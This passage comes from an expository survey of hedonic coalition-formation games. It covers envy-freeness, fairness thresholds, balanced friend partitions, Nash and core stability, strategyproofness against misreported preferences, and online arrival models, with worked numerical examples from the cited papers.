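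Deciding whether a game has a partition that is both envy-free and Nash stable is NP-complete, even if values are symmetric. The proof starts from the problem of choosing triples that cover every element exactly once. Each element gets a copy of the three-agent game. The conflict in a copy disappears only if its Y gets a value of 3 outside the copy, since X and Z can then both stay alone. Y can get exactly 3 by joining an agent that represents a triple containing its element, worth 2.8, and the Ys of the triple's other two elements, worth 0.1 each. This works for every copy at once only if some of the triples together cover every element exactly once.

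Deciding whether a partition can be both envy-free and Pareto optimal is harder still. Aziz and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems for which a fast algorithm could check a proposed solution if it also got instant answers to NP questions. The algorithm would need those answers here because checking Pareto optimality is coNP-complete. The proof turns the division of goods among people into a hedonic game in which both the people and the goods are agents. The people dislike each other too much to share a coalition, and the goods are indifferent to everyone.

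### Envy that others would support

In the three-agent game, Y has no reason to prefer Z to X, so Z may not have a legitimate complaint. Envy is called justified if all the envied agent's partners would prefer the swap, and weakly justified if none of them would object. Barrot and Yokoo give an example with four agents. Agents 1, 2 and 3 are together and value each other at 2. Agent 4 is alone and incompatible with 1, while 4 and each of agents 2 and 3 value each other at x. If x is positive, 4 envies 1. At x = 1, agents 2 and 3 would object to the swap. At x = 2, they would be indifferent, so the envy is weakly justified. At x = 3, they would prefer the swap, so the envy is justified.

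The conflict remains even if we rule out only justified envy. A partition is individually stable if no agent wants to be alone or to join a coalition whose members would not object. Barrot and Yokoo construct a symmetric game with six agents in which no partition is both individually stable and free of justified envy. Deciding whether a symmetric game has a partition with both properties is NP-complete. In another symmetric game, with nine agents, every Pareto optimal partition contains justified envy.

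The conflict disappears under friends appreciation. Barrot and Yokoo give a fast algorithm that always finds an envy-free, Pareto optimal and individually stable partition for a class of games that includes friends appreciation games. If every agent has a friend, the result is the full grouping, and no agent envies another because no other coalition contains any of its friends.

However, this partition can be very bad for the worst-off agent. In the circle of 100 agents, those with only one friend get 0.02, but would get 1 if the circle were split into pairs. That split would not be a Pareto improvement, because the agents with two friends would drop from 1.03 to 1. A partition can therefore be both envy-free and Pareto optimal while giving its worst-off agents a fiftieth of what they could have had.

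### The latecomer, the whole group and the divider

To check for envy, agents must inspect other coalitions. In *An Axiomatic and Computational Analysis of Altruism, Fairness, and Stability*, Kerkmann (2022) objects that this fits poorly with hedonic games, where agents care only about their own coalition. In *Local Fairness in Hedonic Games via Individual Threshold Coalitions*, Nguyen and Rothe (2016) propose three fairness standards that avoid this problem. Each standard gives every agent a threshold that depends only on that agent's own preferences, and a partition is fair if every agent reaches its threshold.

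Under min-max fairness, the agent imagines arriving after the others have formed coalitions. Since it had no say in how they formed, it may join whichever one it likes best. Its threshold is the value it would get from this choice if the others had formed the partition that is worst for it.

Under grand-coalition fairness, the threshold is what the agent would get if all agents formed a single coalition. Nguyen and Rothe interpret this as a kind of average, because that coalition includes all the agent's friends and all its enemies.

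Under max-min fairness, the agent divides the others into coalitions without knowing which one it will join. It must accept even the coalition it likes least, so it chooses the division that makes that coalition as good for it as possible.

In all three cases, the agent may choose to be alone instead, so no threshold is below 0.

| Standard | How the others are divided | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
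| Min-max | As badly as possible for the agent | Its best option |
| Grand coalition | Not at all | The whole group, or being alone |
| Max-min | As well as possible for the agent | The worst coalition, or being alone |

Max-min fairness is at least as demanding as grand-coalition fairness, which is at least as demanding as min-max fairness. Under max-min fairness, the divider can leave the others in one coalition, so its threshold is at least the grand-coalition threshold. Under min-max fairness, the latecomer may find the others in one coalition, so its threshold is at most the grand-coalition threshold.

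In additive games, max-min and grand-coalition fairness coincide, because an agent gains nothing by dividing the others. If the others are together worth 12 to the agent, the parts of any division add up to 12, so they cannot all be worth more than 12. If the others are together worth less than 0, at least one part is worth less than 0, and the agent would rather be alone.

Nguyen and Rothe note that max-min fairness is the weakest of the comparable standards for dividing goods. Someone dividing goods has to make a separate share for each person, since two people cannot have the same good. In a hedonic game, however, an agent can keep all potential partners in one coalition and share them with everyone else.

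### Claims that cannot all be met

Nguyen and Rothe give a three-player example in which no partition is min-max fair:

| | Value of 1 | Value of 2 | Value of 3 | Min-max threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To player 1 | – | −10 | 15 | 5 |
| To player 2 | −100 | – | 20 | 0 |
| To player 3 | 10 | 20 | – | 20 |

If player 1 arrives late and finds players 2 and 3 apart, it can join 3 and get 15. If they are together, it can join both and get 15 − 10 = 5, so its threshold is 5. Player 2 could get 20 if the others were apart, but if they were together it would rather stay alone, so its threshold is 0. Player 3 would get 30 if the others were together, but only 20 if they were apart, so its threshold is 20.

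Player 1 can reach 5 only with player 3, and player 3 can reach 20 only with player 2. All three would therefore have to be together, but player 2 would then get −80. The highest minimum in this game is 0, for example when players 2 and 3 are together and player 1 is alone. No partition in this game is min-max fair, including those that achieve this minimum.

Symmetric games always have a min-max fair partition, but they may have no partition that meets the stronger standards. In the game with X, Y and Z, Y's min-max threshold is 3, because X and Z might be in separate coalitions. Its grand-coalition threshold is 6, which it can reach only if all three are together. X and Z would then get −4 each, below their threshold of 0.

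In additive games generally, deciding whether a partition meets the grand-coalition standard is easy, since each threshold is a simple sum. Deciding whether any such partition exists is NP-complete, and so is the equivalent question for max-min fairness. Nguyen and Rothe again use the problem of splitting numbers evenly. With the numbers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the game has an agent for each number, two hubs, two sponsors and one outsider. The nonzero values are as follows:

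- Each number's agent values each hub at 1 and the outsider at −1, so its threshold is 1.
- Each hub values each sponsor at 6 and each number's agent at minus its number, so its threshold is 12 − 12 = 0.
- The sponsors value each other at −1, so their threshold is 0 and they must be apart.

Each number's agent needs a hub to reach its threshold. The hubs cannot share a coalition, because all the numbers' agents would then be in it too, and offsetting their numbers would take both sponsors. Each hub can therefore have only one sponsor, which offsets numbers that sum to at most 6. Everyone can reach their threshold only if the numbers split into two sets that each sum to 6.

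For min-max fairness, even deciding whether one agent's threshold is at least a given number is coNP-complete, because the threshold depends on every way the other agents could divide into coalitions. Deciding whether a min-max fair partition exists is NP-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ. Nguyen and Rothe leave open whether this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### What min-max fairness costs

Nguyen and Rothe also study how much min-max fairness can reduce total welfare in symmetric games. If no value is negative, the highest total is at most n − 1 times the total of any min-max fair partition. The bound is tight for an even number of agents who all value each other equally. An agent who arrives last might find all the others alone and be able to join only one of them, so one partner is enough to meet its claim. With 100 such agents, a partition into 50 pairs is therefore fair, although the grand coalition has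 99 times its total welfare.

In any symmetric game, every partition with the highest total welfare is min-max fair, so requiring min-max fairness does not reduce the highest achievable total. Suppose an agent in such a partition got less than its threshold. The threshold is based on the worst possible partition of the others, so in the actual one the agent could get at least that much by moving. By symmetry, the other agents would together gain as much from the move as the agent itself. The total would then rise, which is impossible because it was already the highest.

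Min-max fairness is thus too weak to constrain a designer who maximizes total welfare in a symmetric game. It also permits a partition that loses 99 per cent of the total, as the 50 pairs do. Nguyen and Rothe call their results on the price unsatisfactory. When values are not symmetric, the standard can rule out the partition with the highest total. If X values Y at 10 and Y values X at −1, the total is highest when they stay together, but Y's threshold is 0, so min-max fairness requires them to separate.

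None of the three standards helps the worst-off agents in the four-agent line. All thresholds are 0, so pairing B with C and leaving A and D alone is fair by every standard. If the incompatible agents value each other at −4 instead of −20, the standards even rule out the partition that is best for the worst-off. B's min-max threshold is then 6, because in the worst arrangement of the other agents, C is with D and A is alone, and B does best by joining C and D for 10 − 4. B's grand-coalition threshold is 7. But B gets only 1 in {A,B}, {C,D}, which is still the only partition that gives all four agents a positive value. Pairing B with C gives both of them 10 and leaves A and D with 0, which is all A and D can claim.

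These standards entitle an agent to more if it values the other agents more. A and D have weak claims because they value few of the others, which is also why they are badly off.

### Dividing friends into equal groups

Since 2022, much of the research on envy has concerned groups of fixed or nearly equal size. These size limits rule out the two trivial envy-free partitions. Envy is also easy to analyze when all groups are pairs, because taking someone's place means getting their partner. A division into pairs is therefore envy-free only if everyone is paired with a favorite.

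Groups of three are much harder. *Envy-freeness in 3D hedonic games* (McKay, Cseh and Manlove, 2022) shows that an envy-free partition may not exist even if all friendships are mutual and nobody has more than two friends. In this case a fast algorithm can decide whether one exists, but the problem is NP-complete if agents can have three friends. The problem is easier if only justified envy must be ruled out. If every value is 0 or 1, a partition without justified envy always exists and a fast algorithm finds it, even if friendships are one-sided. If values of 2 are also possible, such a partition may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete.

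Another approach is to allow a little envy. *Partitioning Friends Fairly* (Li, Micha and colleagues, 2023) studies how to divide agents into k groups whose sizes differ by at most one, when friendships are mutual and each has a value of 1. It calls a partition envy-free up to r if no agent could gain more than r friends in its group by taking another agent's place.

Even r = 1 is not always possible. Suppose nine agents come from three families of three, and each is friends with everyone outside its own family. If they are divided into groups of four and five, the smaller group must include two members of the same family. If the third member is in the larger group, each of these two has two friends but would have four in the third member's place. If all three are in the smaller group, each has only one friend but would have four in the place of anyone in the larger group.

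Li and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can always limit envy to a constant times √((n/k) ln k). The algorithm spreads each agent's friends almost evenly over the groups, so no group is much more attractive than another. They conjecture that envy can always be limited to two friends.

Their work also includes an example where limiting envy conflicts with total welfare. Suppose 100 agents are divided into two groups of 50, and 52 of them are all friends with each other while the other 48 have no friends. Total welfare is highest, at 2,452, when 50 of the friends are together. The two friends left out then have only each other, and each could gain 48 friends by taking someone's place in the other group. Splitting the friends 26 and 26 gives each of them 25 friends and limits envy to one friend, but total welfare drops to 1,300. Minimum welfare is 0 in both cases because 48 agents have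 no friends, so it doesn't reflect how the two left-out friends fare. Leximin also compares the next worst-off agents, so it favors the even split.

The even split is also vulnerable because 50 of the friends would all gain by forming their own group. In the partition with the highest total, no group of 50 has such an incentive, so that partition is in the core. Li and colleagues show that a partition cannot always achieve the best results on both envy and the core. Viswanathan (*Some Improved Results on Fair and Balanced Graph Partitions*, 2026) proves that some partition always comes reasonably close to both. If an agent's d friends are spread evenly over the k groups, about d/k of them are in its own group. No other group is then much better, and no new group could give it more than about k times as many friends. A fast algorithm can find such a partition if group sizes may vary slightly.

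The guarantee is informative only for large networks. With the constants in Viswanathan's proof, the limit on envy for 100 agents in two groups is above 300 friends, but no agent can have more than 99. Spreading friends evenly across k groups can also greatly reduce the total, since it keeps only about one friendship in k. At Waxman and colleagues' third school, which had five classes, it would achieve about 330 of the 1,635 possible points, whereas KaHIP achieved 1,318. Pupils would have little reason to envy another class mainly because every class would separate them from most of their friends.

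### Shares when the number of groups is fixed

*Balanced and Fair Partitioning of Friends* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) adapts more standards from the division of goods to the division of agents into k groups of nearly equal size. These include proportionality, which entitles an agent to 1/k of the value of all its friends, and the maximin share, which is the divider's threshold when the number of groups is fixed. The divider can no longer keep everyone together, so the maximin share is never higher than the proportional share. If all friends count the same, the maximin share is the number of friends divided by k, rounded down.

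Even this weaker claim cannot always be met. Suppose two popular agents are friends with each other and with three other agents, who are not friends among themselves. If the five are split into a group of two and a group of three, each popular agent can claim two friends and each of the others can claim one. The others each get a friend only if both groups contain a popular agent, but then the popular agent in the smaller group has just one friend.

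Deligkas and colleagues find better results when the friendship network is a tree. There is then always a partition that gives every agent their maximin share, and also one in which any agent's envy of another group would disappear if a single agent were removed from that group. Fast algorithms find both if values are additive. Full envy-freeness and proportionality remain hard even when the agents form a line, if friends can differ in value.

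The maximin share guarantees little to agents with few friends. A pupil who names three friends in a school with four or more classes has a maximin share of 0, so any division satisfies it, even one that puts the pupil in a class with none of those friends.

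## Will agents stay in a fair partition, and will they report their preferences honestly?

A designer who protects the worst-off agent usually has to ask other agents to give something up. Those agents may then leave their coalitions. They may also lie about their preferences beforehand, since the designer often learns these only by asking.

### Who can move and who can object

Game theorists define stability by the moves that agents can make. A partition is Nash stable if no single agent would gain by moving. It is individually stable if any move that benefits the agent would make some member of the coalition it joins worse off. It is core stable if no set of agents can form a new coalition that all of them prefer to their current ones.

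In the four-agent line, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} is Nash stable. B would like to work with C, but joining C and D would give it 10 − 20 = −10, because it is incompatible with D. C has the same problem with A, and A and D would lose by moving anywhere. However, B and C can leave together and get 10 each instead of 1, so the partition is not core stable.

The only core stable partition is {A}, {B,C}, {D}. B and C both gain by forming a pair unless one of them already gets at least 10. B can get 10 only in a coalition that includes C and excludes D. If A is also in that coalition, A gets −19 and leaves. The same reasoning applies to C. Requiring core stability therefore eliminates the whole gain in minimum welfare, which falls from 1 back to 0.

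The partition {A,B}, {C,D} may not even be Nash stable if the incompatibilities are milder. Suppose the incompatible agents value each other at −4 instead of −20. B can then leave A, join C and D, and get 10 − 4 = 6. This leaves D with 1 − 4 = −3, so D leaves as well, and the agents end up in {A}, {B,C}, {D}. If D can veto B's arrival, B stays with A, so the original partition is individually stable but not Nash stable.

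Letting a coalition's members veto newcomers does not prevent a move they welcome. In the enemies aversion game where A, B and C are mutual friends and D's only friend is B, the partition {A,C}, {B,D} is not even individually stable, because B would rather join A and C, and both would accept B.

### Why the highest total resists individual moves

Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that in a symmetric additively separable game, a partition with the highest total welfare is always Nash stable. When an agent moves, its old partners together lose as much as it gives up, and its new partners together gain as much as it receives. If the agent gains 5 overall, total welfare rises by 10. So no agent can gain by moving when total welfare is already at its maximum.

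A move that benefits the mover raises the total, but it can lower the minimum by hurting the agents left behind. With incompatibilities of −4, B's move raises the total from 4 to 14 and lowers the minimum from 1 to −3. D's departure then raises the total to 20.

As *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) points out, such moves must eventually end in a Nash stable partition, since the total cannot rise forever. With 100 agents who value each other at 1 or −1, this happens quickly. If everyone starts alone, the total can rise from 0 to at most 9,900, and each move adds at least 2, so the process ends after at most 4,950 moves. But when the values are very large, each move may raise the total by only a tiny fraction of its size, and the process can take far too long.

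Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, prove that finding a Nash stable partition in these games is PLS-complete. In a PLS (polynomial local search) problem, the goal is a solution that no local step can improve, and a fast algorithm can find an improving step whenever one exists. PLS-complete problems are the hardest of these, and researchers believe that no fast algorithm solves them.

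Finding an individually stable partition is also PLS-complete. But Gairing and Savani show that the moves end quickly if a majority of the members with an opinion must approve both an agent's arrival and its departure. Each move then increases the number of friendly pairs within coalitions minus the number of hostile pairs. With 100 agents, this difference can increase at most 9,900 times, however large the values are.

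Games that are not symmetric may have no Nash stable partition. For example, if X values Y at 10 and Y values X at −1, X always wants to join Y and Y always wants to leave. Deciding whether a Nash stable or individually stable partition exists is NP-hard in general, and deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard even in symmetric games.

### Groups can undo a partition that is best by both measures

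The core stable partition has the highest total in the original line, but not in every case. Suppose A and B value each other at 9 instead of 1, as do C and D. B and C still value each other at 10, and all other pairs value each other at −20. The partition {A,B}, {C,D} gives everyone 9, for a total of 36, which is the best possible for both the total and the worst-off agent. But B and C would leave together to get 10 each. The only core stable partition is {B,C}, {A}, {D}, which has a total of 20 and gives A and D nothing.

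Brânzei and Larson, in *Coalitional Affinity Games and the Stability Gap*, call this kind of loss in total welfare the stability gap. For one class of games, they prove that the gap is at most a factor of 2 and that this bound is tight. The gap is 1.8 in the example and approaches 2 as the 9s approach 10. The loss to the worst-off agents has no such limit, since they fall from 9 to 0.

Under friends appreciation, core stability is bad for agents whose friendships are one-sided. In the earlier three-agent example, agent 1 regards 2 as a friend, while 2 and 3 regard each other as friends. If all three are together, each gets 2/3. But 2 and 3 can leave together and get 1 each, leaving agent 1 alone with 0.

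*Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences* (Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen, 2023) proves the general rule behind this example. In every coalition of a core stable partition, a chain of friendships must lead from each member to every other. If some members have no chain to a particular agent, they regard everyone who has one as an enemy, so they gain by leaving together.

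In the two-way grouping, any member of a coalition can be reached from any other through a chain of agents who each name the next. The largest coalitions with this property always form a core stable partition, and a fast algorithm finds them. In the full grouping, a link counts regardless of which agent named the other.

If all friendships are mutual, the two groupings are the same, so protecting the worst-off agent is largely compatible with core stability. If every agent also has at least two friends, this partition is core stable and achieves more than half of both the highest possible minimum utility and the highest possible total utility.

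### How badly off can an agent be in a stable partition?

*On the Performance of Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj, 2019) measures stable partitions by the utility of the worst-off agent. In a modified fractional game, an agent's utility is the average value it assigns to the other members of its coalition. Two friends who value each other at 1 therefore get 1 each as a pair, instead of the 1/2 they would get if the average also counted the agent itself, at value 0.

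The price of anarchy is the highest possible minimum divided by the minimum in the worst stable partition. It measures how far the minimum can fall if the agents may settle into any stable partition. The price of stability uses the best stable partition instead, so it measures how far the minimum must fall when a designer can choose among stable partitions.

When no value is negative, both prices for Nash stability can reach n − 1 but not exceed it. An agent can join its favorite partner's coalition without permission, so a Nash stable partition must already give it at least what it would get by joining. That is at least 1/(n − 1) of the value it places on that partner, even if the coalition would then include everyone, and no partition can give it more than the full value.

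Suppose 100 agents stand in a line and each is friends only with its neighbors. If they all form one coalition, the two at the ends get 1/99 each. Nobody can gain by leaving, since no other coalition exists to join. Splitting the line into 50 pairs would give everyone 1, so the price of anarchy for the worst-off agent is 99.

The price of stability can be just as high because several agents may want the same partner. Suppose P has a mutual value of 6 with each of Q, R and S. R and r have a mutual value of 1, as do S and s, and all other values are 0. The pairs {P,Q}, {R,r} and {S,s} give everyone at least 1. But R and S can each get at least 6/5 by joining P, even in a coalition of all six, and r and s will follow them because r values only R and s values only S. The only Nash stable partition therefore puts all six together, which leaves r and s with 1/5 each.

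Core stability can leave an agent with nothing, because nobody has to admit it to a coalition. Suppose X and Y value each other at 2, Y and Z value each other at 1, and X and Z value each other at 0. X and Y get 2 each as a pair, and neither can get that much in any other coalition. So they stay together and Z gets 0, although Z would get 1/2 if all three formed one coalition. Both prices are unbounded in this case.

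*Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj, 2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, gives the corresponding results for total welfare. The table also includes strong Nash stability, under which no group can gain by moving at the same time to new or existing coalitions.

| Stability | Price of stability, minimum | Price of anarchy, minimum | Price of stability, total | Price of anarchy, total |
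|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | n − 1 | n − 1 | grows in proportion to n | grows in proportion to n |
| Core | no limit | no limit | 2 | at most 4 |
| Strong Nash, values 0 or 1 | 1 in some networks, otherwise open | at least about n/4 | 1 | 2 |

Requiring core stability therefore reduces total welfare by at most three quarters, but it may leave the worst-off agent with nothing. If no value is negative, one can find a core stable partition by pairing the two agents who value each other most, then repeating this with the remaining agents. Each pair is stable because neither member can do better with anyone still available. This procedure serves the agents with the best opportunities first, and those left at the end may get nothing because no one already paired would gain by switching to them.

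In some networks, a partition can be both fair and stable. Suppose every friendship is between a baker and a miller, and all friendships are worth 1. Then some partition that maximizes the lowest utility consists of stars, groups in which one central agent is friends with all the others. The central agent gets 1 and each of the k outer agents gets 1/k, so an outer agent wants to move to a less crowded star. If it leaves a star with four outer agents for one with two, both stars end up with three, and the lowest utility in the two stars rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

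Monaco and colleagues prove that such moves always improve the leximin comparison and lead to a strong Nash stable partition. The price of stability is therefore 1 for these networks, and also for networks in which nobody has more than two friends. It remains open for other networks in which all friendships count the same.

### Gaining by understating one's preferences

Agents who cannot leave may still influence the partition by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a designer asks the four agents in the line for their values and picks the best partition by leximin. If everyone is honest, B is with A and gets 1. If B instead claims to value A at −1, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} appears to give B a negative utility. The best partition by leximin is then {A}, {B,C}, {D}, and B gets 10.

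An agent can also gain by understating all its values in proportion. Suppose X and W are incompatible, as are Y and Z, so only two partitions give everyone a partner they can work with:

| Partition | X | Y | Z | W | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {X,Y}, {Z,W} | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {X,Z}, {Y,W} | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A designer who maximizes the minimum picks the first partition. If X reports half of its true values, it appears to get 2.5 in the first partition and 4 in the second. The minimums are then 2.5 and 3, so the designer picks the second partition, and X gets 8 instead of 5. X gains by seeming harder to satisfy than it is, and the other three get less. By contrast, a rule that maximizes the total rewards agents who exaggerate their values.

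In friend-and-enemy games, agents cannot rescale their values, but they can misreport who their friends are. In the enemies aversion game where D's only friend is B, leximin pairs B with D if B is honest. If B calls D an enemy, any coalition that includes D and someone else appears to give at least one member a negative utility, so leximin leaves D alone and puts A, B and C together. B then gets 2 instead of 1.

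Under friends appreciation, the lottery that protects agents with few friends has a similar problem. In the 100-agent example, the lottery picks the full grouping or the minimal grouping with equal probability. The minimal grouping follows only the friendships of agents with a single friend. Agent 100, whose friends are 1 and 3, gets 0.515 on average if it reports its friends honestly.

If agent 100 names only agent 1 as a friend, the full grouping stays the same, because agents 3 to 99 still name agent 100. But the minimal grouping now puts agent 100 with agents 1 and 2, which gives it 0.99 and raises its average to 1.01. The rule gives priority to agents with one friend, so an agent with more friends can gain by reporting only one.

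### Rules that make honesty safe

A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Designers in other fields often achieve this with payments, but Flammini and colleagues note that legal, ethical or practical obstacles can rule them out.

Without payments, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a finite approximation ratio for total welfare in general additively separable games. A two-agent example in which Y values X at −1 proves this. If X values Y at 10, a rule with a finite ratio must put them together, because total welfare is 9 together and 0 apart. If X values Y at 1/2, the rule must separate them, because total welfare together would be −1/2. An X whose true value is 1/2 can then gain by reporting 10.

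Friends appreciation is much more favorable because the full grouping is strategyproof. This grouping places every agent with all its friends. If an agent leaves a friend off its list, either other friendships keep the two together or the agent loses that friend, and this loss outweighs the benefit of avoiding any number of enemies. If it lists an enemy as a friend, it can only add enemies to its group.

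For total welfare, Flammini and colleagues prove that this rule has a ratio of at most n. The version that first splits the agents randomly into halves has an average ratio of 4. It is also strategyproof, because the agents' reports do not affect the random split. No deterministic strategyproof rule can have a ratio below 2.

Elkind and colleagues protect the worst-off agent by using the full grouping, which also gives agents no reason to misreport their preferences. The lottery improves on their guarantee for the worst-off agent when some agent has only one friend, but as the example shows, it is not strategyproof.

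Under enemies aversion, the algorithm that pairs each agent in turn with its first available mutual friend is strategyproof. A matched agent already has the best outcome the algorithm gives anyone. An unmatched agent has no mutual friends left, and pretending to like an enemy can only pair it with that enemy. The algorithm's approximation ratio for total welfare is also close to the best any fast algorithm can achieve.

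The order of the agents matters for the worst-off agent, though. If B, C and E are mutual friends and A's only friend is B, an order that starts with B and C may pair them and leave A and E alone. Everyone could have had a friend, so this rule has no finite ratio for minimum welfare.

If computing time is not a concern, a strategyproof rule can also achieve the ratio of about 2.4 that Flammini and colleagues report. A natural candidate, which goes back to Dimitrov and Sung, repeatedly makes the largest group of mutual friends a coalition, breaking ties in a fixed order. The resulting partition is also core stable, since the members of any group that wanted to leave would have formed a larger coalition earlier. But in the game with A, B, C and D, this rule puts A, B and C together and leaves D alone.

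A designer may also accept a weaker standard than strategyproofness. A rule is not obviously manipulable if no lie improves either the best or the worst result an agent could get across all possible reports by the others. Under such a rule, an agent who knows what the others will report may still gain by lying. Flammini and colleagues show that their deterministic algorithm for friends appreciation meets this standard. Its ratio for total welfare is close to 4 when n is large.

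### Requiring both stability and honesty

Klaus and colleagues prove that under friends appreciation, the two-way grouping is the only rule that is both core stable and strategyproof. It also prevents groups from gaining by lying together. A designer who insists on both properties therefore cannot choose a different rule to protect the worst-off agent.

The two-way grouping can leave some agents worse off, as an example with four agents in a circle shows. Agent 1's only friend is 2, and agent 3's only friend is 4. Agents 2 and 4 are each friends with both 1 and 3. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} give everyone a utility of 1. They are core stable because agents 1 and 3 already have their favorite coalitions, and agents 2 and 4 are enemies, so they would not leave to form a pair. The two-way grouping puts all four together, which gives agents 1 and 3 only 1/2 each.

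Suppose a rule always picks a core stable partition, and here it picks the pairs. Agent 4 would prefer to be with both its friends, so it might name only agent 1 as a friend. The core then contains at most two partitions: everyone together, or {1,2} with 3 and 4 alone. To give agent 4 no reason to lie, the rule must choose the second.

But in another game, agent 4 really has only agent 1 as a friend. If agent 2 names only agent 3, the reported friendships form a single loop. The only core stable partition then puts everyone together, which gives agent 2 both its friends instead of one. So under any rule that chooses the fair pairs in the original game, an agent must be able to gain by lying in one of these situations.

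### When a planner can ignore stability

How much stability matters depends on what agents can do. Two pupils in different classes cannot open a third one, so a school need not worry about core stability. Individual pupils may still ask to switch classes, which makes Nash stability relevant, or individual stability if the new class can refuse them. Founders of a company or members of a political party can leave together, so core stability is the right test for them. Pagano and Schlenga consider welfare goals especially suitable when a central coordinator can implement them.

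If agents can leave as a group, announcing a fair partition may achieve nothing. In the four-agent line, B and C leave, and A and D are as badly off as if the designer had not intervened. One remedy is a subsidy. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach 2009) studies games in which an outside party pays agents on condition that they stay in their coalitions.

If utility in the line is measured in money and B and C cannot pay each other, paying B 9 to stay with A is enough to stop B and C from pairing up. B then has 10 and gains nothing by leaving, and C cannot form the pair alone. If B and C can pay each other, the subsidy has to be 18, because together they now get 2 and could earn 20. Either amount exceeds the 2 that A and D gain in total, so the subsidy makes sense only if the payer gives A and D considerable priority.

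Even if a planner can stop agents from leaving their groups, they may still misreport their preferences. If a school promises to place every pupil with at least one friend they name, pupils have a reason to name only their best friend, since a longer list lets the school keep its promise with someone else. Requiring three names helps only partly, because a pupil can add two classmates who are sure to be placed elsewhere. A planner that can observe how well agents work together is in a stronger position, because it does not have to ask them.

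## What can be guaranteed when agents arrive one at a time?

The guarantees so far assume that the designer knows all the agents before forming any coalition. But a research institute that hires over several years has to assign each person to a department without knowing who will come later, and an online game has to assign players to rooms as they log in. Both examples come from *On the Online Coalition Structure Generation Problem* by Flammini, Monaco and colleagues (2021), which introduced the online model of coalition formation.

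In this model, agents arrive one at a time, and each arrival reveals the values between the new agent and those already present. The algorithm must then immediately add the new agent to an existing coalition or start a new one, and it can never move anyone afterwards. It has no information about how many more agents will come or what they will be like.

The competitive ratio measures how much an algorithm loses by not knowing which agents will arrive later. It is defined like the approximation ratio, except that the worst case covers all arrival orders as well as all games. Many papers state the inverse, so a ratio of 3 appears as 1/3. Since the loss comes from missing information, unlimited computing power does not remove it.

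### An early pair can shut out a later arrival

Suppose X and Y arrive first and value each other at 1. If the algorithm keeps them apart and nobody else comes, the total is 0 when 2 was possible. A deterministic algorithm with a finite ratio must therefore pair them. Then Z arrives, who has a mutual value of 10 with X and −10 with Y. These values cancel out if Z joins the pair, so the total is 2 whether Z joins or stays alone. It would have been 20 if X had still been free to pair with Z.

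If the 10s are replaced by 1,000s, the best possible total is 1,000 times the algorithm's. So no deterministic algorithm has a finite ratio for total welfare if values can be arbitrarily large. Flammini and colleagues obtain finite ratios by assuming that every nonzero value is between 1 and W in absolute value. The ratio is still at least W(n − 2), because many agents similar to Z may arrive. If 98 of them arrive and are indifferent to each other, the algorithm's total stays at 2, while putting them all with X would give 2 × 98 × W. For W = 10, that is 980 times the algorithm's total.

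A greedy algorithm places each newcomer in the coalition where it raises total welfare most, or alone if it would not raise total welfare in any coalition. Its ratio is the larger of W(n − 2) and n − 1, which is essentially optimal in this model.

Limiting coalitions to α members lowers the best ratio to 2W(α − 1), because the best partition can no longer put everyone with X. Limiting the number of coalitions has the opposite effect. If only two are allowed, no deterministic algorithm has a finite ratio, even when no value exceeds 1. Suppose the first arrivals are all worth 0 to each other. By the third arrival at the latest, two of them must share a coalition. The next agent is worth 1 to one of these two, −1 to the other and 0 to everyone else. The total is then 0 wherever this agent goes, although 2 was possible.

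### When the goal is to protect the worst-off agent

Cohen and Agmon (2025), in *Egalitarianism in Online Coalition Formation*, were the first to study minimum welfare in this model. Their games are symmetric and additively separable. An adversary chooses the values and the arrival order, and decides after each placement whether to send another agent or stop.

If values can be negative, they find that no algorithm has a finite ratio in general, with or without limits on the number and size of coalitions. For the minimum, this remains true even if every value is 1 or −1. Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a line, neighbors value each other at 1, and all other pairs value each other at −1. B and C arrive first. If the algorithm keeps them apart and no one else arrives, both get 0 instead of 1. If it pairs them and A and D then arrive, neither A nor D can get more than 0, although the pairs {A,B}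 and {C,D} would have given everyone 1. In this example, the algorithm can still achieve at least half of the highest total by pairing B and C.

An algorithm that flips a coin to decide whether to pair B and C avoids this trap half the time. But suppose the adversary sets the trap in ten separate groups, where agents in different groups dislike each other, and flips a coin for each group to decide whether it is only a pair or a line of four. Every agent gets positive utility only if the algorithm guesses right in all ten groups, which happens with probability at most 1 in 1,024.

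Even without negative values, no algorithm has a finite ratio if coalition sizes are limited. In the line, replacing the −1s with 0s and allowing at most two agents per coalition has the same effect, because B and C fill their coalition and neither A nor D can join it.

When there is no size limit and no value is negative, Cohen and Agmon require at least two coalitions. This rules out the grand coalition, since a hospital, for example, cannot put all its doctors in one department. Of their settings, this is the only one where they find that a finite ratio is possible. A simple randomized algorithm is optimal in this setting, and no deterministic algorithm does better. Their three-page paper gives no numerical ratios, but they write in the abstract that under a worst-case adversary "no algorithm has a non-trivial competitive ratio, if at all".

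In this setting, an algorithm needs randomness to guarantee anything. Suppose P and Q arrive first and are worth 0 to each other. If a deterministic algorithm puts them together, the adversary sends one agent whose only friend is P and another whose only friend is Q. The four cannot all be together, so someone ends up in a group without a friend, although two pairs would have given everyone one. If the algorithm separates P and Q, the adversary sends an agent who is the only friend of both, followed by two agents who are friends with each other. Either P or Q then ends up without a friend, although everyone could have had one. Flipping a coin helps only if the adversary cannot see the result before choosing the next agent.

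### Arrivals in random order

Bullinger and Romen study total welfare when the adversary still chooses the game but the agents arrive in random order. The guarantee then no longer depends on the size of the values.

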